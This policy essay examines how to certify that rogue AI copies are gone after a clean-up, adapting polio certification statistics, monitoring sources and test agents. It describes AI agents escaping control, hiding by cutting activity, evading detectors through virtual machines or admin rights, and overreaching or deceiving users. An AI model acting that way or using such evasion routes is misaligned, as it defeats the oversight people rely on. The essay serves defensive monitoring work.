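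In 2022 the commission that certifies polio eradication concluded that the traditional three-year wait might no longer be justifiable, because sewage testing and genetic analysis could give confidence sooner (Global Polio Eradication Initiative, *GCC reviews global certification criteria*, 2022). The commission also wanted to consider each area separately because conditions differ so much between countries.

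A three-year benchmark still seems to guide planning for polio certification. The *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication, 2026) concludes that even if transmission stopped at the end of 2026, which the Commission considers highly unlikely, certification could not follow before 2029. *Pakistan eyes polio-free status by 2029-30* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that Pakistan must halt transmission by early 2027 to meet a three-year benchmark.

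The commission also wants certified regions to show that they would have detected the virus if it had been circulating. A lack of cases isn't enough, because a region that doesn't look for cases won't find any. Even a working system can fail to report cases that exist. From 12 October 2025, a border closure prevented Afghanistan from sending samples to the laboratory in Pakistan that tests them, and a backlog built up. Until the laboratory tests those samples, the lack of positive results from them is not evidence that the virus is absent.

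A clean-up team would need a similar rule for unexplained alerts. OpenAI's staff had an alert about their agents on 27 June 2026 and let the test continue, so a count of confirmed incidents would have shown none for that day. Silence in recent months is also weaker evidence than earlier silence, because detection takes time. If discovery typically takes four months, as it did in the espionage cases Mandiant investigated, investigators can't yet infer much from the last four months.

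Polio officials use surveys and inventories, rather than disease surveillance, to find virus stored in laboratories. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Key GCC recommendations concerning poliovirus containment* (2025) refers to separate criteria for judging, at certification, whether countries have completed these surveys and inventories. Finding dormant AI copies likewise requires a check of stored material separate from monitoring for active copies.

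### Nigeria's missing two years

Nigeria came close to being wrongly declared free of wild polio. It recorded a case in July 2014 and then no more for two years, and the World Health Organization removed it from the list of endemic countries in 2015.

Researchers had estimated the probability that wild poliovirus was gone from Nigeria, given the lack of new cases. Famulare (2015), in *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?*, put the probability that type 1 was gone at 84% as of March 2015. If it was not gone, the model gave a 95% to 99% chance of a new case by the end of the year. *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* gave a 91% probability in October 2015 that the virus was gone from Kano, the state with the most recent case.

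In July and August 2016, polio paralysed four children in Borno, a state in north-eastern Nigeria. *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues, 2017) reports that the closest known relative of their viruses was last detected in Borno in 2013. The virus had therefore been circulating undetected for about three years.

An 84% forecast can be wrong even if the model is good, since it leaves a 16% chance of survival. The prediction about a new case is a better test of the model. The virus survived, and nobody detected it by the end of 2015, which was very unlikely under the model.

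Famulare's model assumed that surveillance would find cases wherever they occurred. In Borno, an armed insurgency had made about half of all settlements inaccessible, and no polio work took place in the areas insurgents held. Health workers found all four cases in accessible places, but the families of two of the children had come from inaccessible ones, so the workers may have discovered the virus only because people moved.

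The virus was spreading in those areas, but monitoring couldn't detect it, so further silence elsewhere was no evidence about it. Under Bayes' rule, it was like a dormant copy. The probability that investigators set aside for dormant copies should therefore also cover active copies in any country or company that keeps no useful records or won't share them.

### Combining several kinds of surveillance

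In *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007) developed a way to calculate the sensitivity of an animal disease surveillance system from its separate parts. Their method uses a scenario tree, which sets out the steps between an infection and its detection and gives each step a probability. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, scenario trees are now the reference method for showing that a country is free of an animal disease.

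Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, applied the method to Nigeria. For an infection to come to light through a paralysed child, four things have to happen:

- The infection causes paralysis (0.5%).
- Someone reports the case (90%, adjusted for local reporting rates).
- Health workers collect adequate stool samples (95% to 99% on average in 2016–20).
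- The laboratory detects the virus (97%).

Multiplied together, as in the earlier formula for discovering a trace, these give a chance of about 0.4% per infection. The researchers built a second tree for sewage testing. They then combined the results for Nigeria's 774 local government areas to estimate the chance of detecting the virus if at least one person in 100,000 was infected in at least one area.

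The combined sensitivity was only 5% to 9% a month between 2014 and 2016. After 23 months without a detection, the probability that Nigeria was free of the virus was 85%, with an uncertainty interval of 77% to 90%. A simple application of Bayes' rule, with even starting odds and 7% monthly sensitivity, gives 84%, so those two numbers account for most of the result. By August 2020, when Africa received certification, the probability was 98%.

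The calculation also includes a chance of about 0.1% a month that the virus returns from abroad. With 9% monthly sensitivity, this sets another floor of about 1% on the probability of infection, however long nothing is detected. For rogue AI, the equivalent is a new escape. If there were a 1% chance each month that a new population formed, and monitoring had 20% monthly sensitivity, the probability that some population existed would never fall below about 4%. A certificate would therefore go out of date unless monitoring continued.

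The Nigerian results are encouraging, but they are a weak test because there were only two periods to check and the researchers already knew both outcomes. With a less strict design prevalence of one in 10,000, the estimated probability of freedom from the virus would have been high by mid-2015, when the virus was still circulating. The choice of starting probability also had a large effect on the estimate.

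The rate of reported paralysis, one of the method's inputs, may also have been misleading, because it was well above target in most of Nigeria throughout the period even though conflict was disrupting surveillance in the north-east. The method also treats the search for paralysed children and the testing of sewage as independent, although conflict can disrupt both. Investigators who combined electricity, payment and network records would face the same problem, since a country that keeps poor records of one may keep poor records of the others. If they assumed the records were independent, they would overestimate the total sensitivity.

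### Solow's test for extinction

Investigators can also draw on their own record of finds, as biologists do when they use sightings to judge whether a species is extinct. In 1993 the statistician Andrew Solow proposed a simple test. Suppose there were n sightings over a period of length T, the last of them at time L. If the species still exists and people see it at a constant average rate, each sighting is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period. The chance that all of them fall before L is then:

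p = (L / T)^n

Suppose a clean-up team finds ten copies in 12 months, the last at the end of that time, and then none for six months. If copies were still present and as easy to find as before, the probability that all ten finds would fall in the first 12 of the 18 months would be (12/18)^10, or about 1.7%.

The test's weak point is its assumption that the rate of finds is constant. A clean-up finds the easiest copies first, so finds become less frequent even if many copies remain. *Inferring extinction in a declining population* (Solow, 1993) develops a version of the test in which the rate of sightings falls before extinction, and applies it to the black-footed ferret. If the expected rate of finds halves every three months, the chance of the same silence while copies survive rises from 1.7% to about 61%, so the silence is little evidence that the copies are gone. The team would have to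 justify its assumption about the rate before using the test.

Careful searches can also miss a species that is still there. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* gives the example of a snail in the Seychelles that nobody saw between 1997 and 2014, despite exhaustive surveys in 2005 and 2006.

Some sightings may also be doubtful, and *Non homogeneous Poisson process* notes that, in practice, nobody can know which of these are real. In an AI clean-up, they would include incidents in which investigators can't tell whether a person or an agent was responsible. If the team counts such an incident as a find, the period of silence restarts, but if it dismisses the incident, it may be ignoring the only evidence of a survivor.

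### Can methods for polio work for AI?

Polio models benefit from the virus's need to keep infecting new people, which means that a chain of infections eventually dies out or grows large enough to cause a case. Famulare's model estimates how long that takes. The longest silences occur when each infected person infects one other on average, because faster spread produces cases sooner and slower spread dies out.

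An AI copy can stay on the same machine for years without spreading. The nearest equivalent in polio is the few people with weak immune systems who carry vaccine-derived virus for long periods, and Pakistan has 81 sites that test patients with such conditions. Such long persistence in one host is rare in polio but could be normal for rogue AI. The three-year period used for polio therefore has no special meaning for AI copies, although the calculations based on surveillance sensitivity still apply.

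A bigger difference is that a virus doesn't respond to being watched. Poliovirus spreads in the same way whether or not anyone is testing the sewage, while a capable AI population might notice that other copies had disappeared and reduce its activity. Any sensitivity investigators had measured earlier would then be too high. Suppose they believe it is 20% a month, but it has fallen to 2%. After 21 silent months they would put the probability of survivors at 1%, when it should be 40%. They couldn't discover the mistake from the silence, because they would also expect silence if the clean-up had worked.

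No published incident shows a population doing this after a clean-up, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did little to hide from people. But sensitivity can fall even if no copy reacts, because investigators find the most noticeable copies first, as in the earlier example comparing agents with and without their own weights.

Kalkowska and colleagues point out that surveillance may also become less sensitive as time passes after the last case. The polio certification commission is already worried about declining funds, although the disease still paralyses children. It could be even harder to fund years of monitoring that finds no AI copies.

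### Does a quiet population matter?

One reply is that a population which avoids notice by doing less also grows more slowly and causes less harm. This argument works if the chance of discovery is proportional to activity. A copy that ran for one hour a day would then be a twenty-fourth as likely to be found as one that ran all the time, and would do a twenty-fourth of the work. If a full-time copy had a 0.1% chance of being found each month, three silent months would be equally strong evidence against 1,000 full-time copies and against 24,000 that ran for an hour a day. Investigators could then certify a limit on total activity without knowing the number of copies.

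However, the chance of discovery might fall faster than activity, because an owner may investigate a large increase in a bill but ignore a small one. If each halving of a copy's activity cut its chance of discovery to a quarter, reaching a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 24,000 part-time copies would take about six years instead of three months. Harm doesn't have to be proportional to activity either, since an agent can use a stolen password in seconds.

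The reply is more convincing about present than future harm. Quiet copies keep their weights, notes and perhaps some money, and could become more active once monitoring ends. Low activity therefore justifies treating a possible population as less urgent, but not ending the search for it.

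## What monitoring that could certify absence would need

No organisation could carry out such a search today. The records belong to cloud companies, banks, internet providers and the owners of millions of machines, and few of them are looking for rogue copies. A certificate would also need a record of where people looked and found nothing, which ordinary security work rarely produces.

### Six sources of evidence

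| Source | What it would report | Copies it could find | Copies it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies and inference providers | Accounts linked to known copies, attempts to use revoked keys | Copies on rented machines, agents that buy or steal inference | Copies on private hardware, accounts that look ordinary |
| Network operators | Unexpected calls to inference providers, contacts with sinkholes | Agents that call a provider, models split over several devices | A model on one machine that rarely communicates |
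| Payment firms | Stolen or suspicious money that reaches a GPU company | Copies that pay with traceable funds | Copies on hijacked machines, copies with a host who pays |
| Honeypots | Break-in attempts, sometimes the agent's instructions | Copies that look for new machines or open models | Copies that stay where they are |
| Software on users' machines | Programs that call a model and run commands, models in memory | Copies on machines whose owners install it | Copies on all other machines |
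| Public incident reports | Odd behaviour that somebody notices | Copies that deal with people | Copies that deal with nobody, or pass for human |

A copy that runs on a private computer and needs nothing from outside would not show up in the first four sources. Only the computer's owner, or software the owner had installed, could reveal it.

Each source should report regularly, even when it has found nothing, and include the number of accounts or machines it checked. Otherwise, nobody could distinguish a cloud company that had searched and found no copies from one that hadn't searched. Health units that look for polio already send such "zero reports".

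Victims of break-ins could also report more. A cybersecurity practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that company security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this doesn't help them stop it. Adding the question to incident forms would take little effort, though the answer might often be "unknown".

### Open, semi-open and closed records

In a study carried out through the organisation Arcadia Impact, Bollinger and colleagues sort traces by the access an investigator needs. Anyone can examine open traces, such as public code repositories and incident databases. Someone who runs a platform or part of a network can see semi-open traces, such as the internet addresses a machine contacts. Closed traces, such as a provider's logs or the files on a computer, require inside access, a legal order or the machine itself.

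Of the twelve traces they rate, unexpected replication across infrastructure is the closest to a rogue population. They consider it hard to detect from open sources but much easier with regulatory access. One interviewee thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share safety data voluntarily, and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body that would collect open traces and work with national AI safety institutes to reach some of the closed ones. It would be federated, so governments, universities, civil society groups and individual analysts could contribute. They suggest a budget of about $50 million for the first two to three years, mainly from philanthropic foundations, with a limit on any single funder's share.

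This design suits early warning better than certification. The body would have no power to demand records, and it is meant to notice problems before they become irreversible, whereas a certifying body would start work after an escape. A certifying body would need a legal right to see closed records, because open ones reveal only copies that act in public. It would also need strong security, since its evidence would be valuable to spies and to any copy trying to avoid discovery.

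### What people have tried

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects conversations with AI systems that users post on X. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it examined more than 183,000 of these transcripts and found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour, about one in 260. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period. In July 2026 the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents, nearly twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026).

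Few of these incidents would help a clean-up team. In one, a personal agent removed a gym member from the waiting list for a morning class so that its own user could get a place. The Observatory counts an incident only if a user notices it and posts about it, and most of the 2026 reports came from software developers. A rogue copy has no user to post its transcripts. The Observatory could therefore record thousands of incidents when no rogue population existed, or fail to detect a real one.

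Counting the entries in an incident database can also be misleading. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a single entry in its public incident monitor, covers all of July's 300 incidents.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller and more selective catalogue, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. No agent in these cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from logs. This is encouraging for investigators who rely on logs, but a case in which an agent had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to reach the catalogue.

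For software on users' machines, the best test so far is the November 2026 study by Canale and Soulis. Their detector scans company Windows computers every hour. It looks mainly for a program that is connected to a known AI service and has started a command shell, which lets it run commands on the computer. It also uses evidence from installed software, settings and the computer's record of past activity. It doesn't read prompts or block anything, but it requires the user to acknowledge a notice about the company's AI policy.

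The detector flagged none of the nine harmless programs in the test, but it missed one of the 12 artificial agents when run with administrator rights. Canale and Soulis had corrected it after earlier versions made mistakes on some of the same cases, so the result partly shows that the corrections worked. In further trials, it missed an agent that ran for only five seconds and another inside a virtual machine.

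The detector was designed for employees who aren't hiding anything, and its designers accept that a determined user with administrator rights can defeat it. An intruder that controls a computer may have those rights too. The designers also want every report to state what the detector couldn't check, so that nobody takes a lack of findings as proof that no agents are present. A certificate of absence should also state what couldn't be checked.

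### A hundred rogue accounts among ten million

Nine harmless programs are far too few to show how often the detector raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one harmless program in four, it would still have a 7.5% chance of flagging none of the nine. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%, Canale and Soulis would have needed to test about 300 harmless programs without a false alarm.

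Even a 1% false-positive rate would be too high for a large search. Suppose cloud companies and inference providers have ten million accounts between them, and 100 belong to rogue copies. A test that catches 90% of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces 90 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real.

If each alarm takes an hour to check, one round of checks would keep 50 people busy for a year. At $50 an hour, each round would cost $5 million, so monthly rounds would use up the proposed monitoring body's $50 million in ten months.

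Investigators can reduce the false alarms by combining different kinds of evidence. Suppose the first test covers how an account uses its machines, the second its payments and the third its network traffic. Suppose also that all three have the same error rates and that their errors are independent.

| Investigators check accounts flagged by | Rogue accounts | Other accounts | Chance that an alarm is real |
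|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Both of two tests | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| All three tests | 73 | 10 | 88% |

But they now miss 27 rogue accounts instead of 10. The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent. A startup that runs legitimate agents day and night might look unusual in its machine use, payments and traffic at once. If the second test also flagged half of the accounts the first had wrongly flagged, 50,000 false alarms would remain instead of 1,000.

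Investigators could also start from known copies. Suppose 10,000 accounts share a payer, key or address with a known copy, and 50 of these accounts are rogue. The first test alone would give 45 true alarms and about 100 false ones. This is a good way to find more copies but a poor basis for certifying absence, because nobody has checked the accounts of the other 50 copies.

Real tests may have much worse error rates than these, since automatic anomaly detection never really worked for the security engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed. They report that rules people write for known threats have worked better in practice. But an AI safety researcher they interviewed considered anomaly detection the best available way to find threats nobody has seen before.

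Both views could be right after a clean-up. Investigators would have captured some copies and could write detection rules based on how those copies behaved, which the engineer's team could not do for unknown threats. Those rules would find more copies of the same kind, but survivors that behaved differently would show up only as anomalies, if at all.

A successful clean-up also makes each alarm less likely to be real. With one rogue account left instead of 100, the three tests together would still produce about ten false alarms and have a 73% chance of flagging the rogue account. Staff who had dismissed false alarms for months might dismiss a real one too.

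### Measuring sensitivity with test agents

The 90% in this example is an assumption, and a certificate would need a measured figure. A monitoring body could get one by planting harmless test agents and counting how many the monitors find. The results of such tests can be far from what people expect. In 2015, undercover US government testers reportedly got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

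A test agent would do an ordinary task on a rented GPU, a home computer or a company server, with the owner's consent. It would need the same hardware as a rogue copy, but it would be unable to copy itself and would shut down on a fixed date. Only a small team, separate from the monitors, would know where the test agents were. That team would need a complete register of them, because a forgotten test agent would be running with nobody in charge of it. The team could test storage searches similarly, by planting harmless files whose fingerprints were on the search list.

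The number of test agents affects how precisely the monitors' sensitivity can be estimated. Suppose they find 4 of 20 test agents in a month. The best estimate of their monthly chance of detecting a single copy is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. If the starting probability that one copy survives is 50%, bringing it down to 1% would take 8 months without a detection if the true figure were 44%, and more than six years if it were 6%. If they found 40 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 15% and 26%, and the wait would be between 16 and 29 months.

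Tests will often overestimate the monitoring's sensitivity, because test agents resemble the copies their designers can imagine, while real survivors are the copies that earlier searches missed. Designers could reduce this error by modelling test agents on the copies that took investigators longest to find. Tests can also underestimate sensitivity, because a test agent that steals nothing creates no victim who might complain.

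Investigators can get a second estimate by comparing the results of two teams that search independently, as ecologists do when they count animals. Suppose one team finds 40 copies, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If its 30 copies are also 30% of all copies, there are about 100 in total, and the two teams have found 58 of them. This method leaves out any copies that neither team had a chance of finding.

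### What an honest certificate would say

Suppose a monitoring body runs 200 test agents for a year on rented machines and company servers, and the monitors find 12. That is about 0.5% per agent per month. At that rate, 50 real agents on separate machines would have a 95% chance of producing at least one find in a year. But 12 finds are few enough that the true rate could be only half as high, so a careful body would certify against 100 agents instead of 50. It might write:

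> In 2028, monitoring in the 40 countries listed in Annex A found no agent running on Model X, or a known modified version of it, outside human control. If at least 100 such agents had operated throughout the year on separate rented or hijacked machines in those countries, monitoring would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. Three alerts remain unexplained (Annex B). This certificate does not cover stored copies, agents on private hardware, agents that use other models, or other countries. It expires on 30 June 2029.

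The 95% describes how good the monitoring was. The probability that no agents remain also depends on the starting odds and on stored copies. Newspapers would probably shorten this result to "rogue AI eliminated", which would be inaccurate.

The word "separate" matters too, because a hundred agents could share one hijacked server. The body would also have to publish the three unexplained alerts in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether it should have issued the certificate.

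### Who could issue it?

Many of the exclusions in the draft have legal and political causes. Few countries would let inspectors examine every private computer, and most people would object to such inspections. Even modest monitoring raises privacy problems. Canale and Soulis point out that their detector, which records only the names of tools, would gradually build a timeline of when each employee works with an agent. They advise European employers to assume they need a formal data protection assessment first. French companies with at least 50 employees must also consult their works council.

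A monitoring body could collect less data by sending companies a list of known keys, payers and file fingerprints and asking them to report only the matches. This would protect most customers' privacy, but it would find only copies linked to something investigators already knew.

A cloud company may also have reason to keep quiet about a rogue copy, because reporting it could mean admitting that its own security failed. Bollinger and colleagues note that when a software vendor supplies the same agent to hundreds of clients, only the vendor can see patterns across all of them, and it has no obligation to disclose those patterns.

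In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy institute, found that governments were poorly prepared even to recognise such an emergency. Governments had no common framework for analysing loss of control, experts didn't agree on the best warning signs, and there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. The researchers recommended that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and share more information, including about who has computing power.

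The report came out a year before the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let the test continue after an alert suggests that the lack of agreed thresholds was a real weakness. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control still lags behind what AI can do.

RAND also ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought existing capabilities would be insufficient, and participants wanted a detailed response plan before any crisis. These are opinions from a game, but the same disagreement would make certification harder,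 because governments that couldn't agree on whether rogue copies had caused an attack would have trouble agreeing on what a clean-up had to find.

AI has no equivalent of the polio commission, whose certificates governments accept. An AI company shouldn't certify its own clean-up, as OpenAI's overlooked checkpoint shows. AI safety institutes have the expertise, but they can't compel companies to open their records, and the UK institute's access to unreleased models depends on the companies' goodwill. The most realistic issuer might be a group of national institutes, each with new legal powers in its own country. Their certificate would cover only those countries. After it was issued, copies elsewhere could still rent machines or break into servers in those countries.

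### One certificate or permanent surveillance?

During a clean-up, governments might restrict GPU rentals or order companies to keep records, measures that people wouldn't accept in normal times. A one-time certificate with a published standard would give governments a point at which to end these measures, and give companies a reason to cooperate until then.

But a certificate doesn't protect against a stored copy that someone restarts the following month, or against a new escape. Suppose someone restarts one copy and the population doubles every month. If monitors notice after two months, they have to deal with four copies. If monitoring has ended and nobody notices for a year, there will be about 4,000.

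Keeping up the full search forever would be expensive and intrusive, and Bollinger and colleagues warn that attention to AI safety can fade once governments have taken their first steps. A lighter system could keep the cheaper parts, such as honeypots, alerts on revoked keys and regular zero reports from cloud companies, and end the broad searches of accounts and private machines. This seems better than either certifying absence once or continuing the full search indefinitely.

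The lighter system would need a re-emergence plan specifying what evidence reopens the search, who can order a shutdown, and who keeps the captured copies for comparison. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of warning levels. At the highest level, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures don't work. A re-emergence plan would have to take effect at a much lower level. One confirmed copy should be enough to suspend the certificate, and each unexplained alert should be assigned to a named person with a deadline. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers practise their escalation procedures regularly, which would be even more important in a system that might go years without finding a copy.

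The monitoring body could run the test agents again every year and renew the certificate only if the monitors still found enough of them. Otherwise the certificate would lapse, even if nobody had found a rogue copy.
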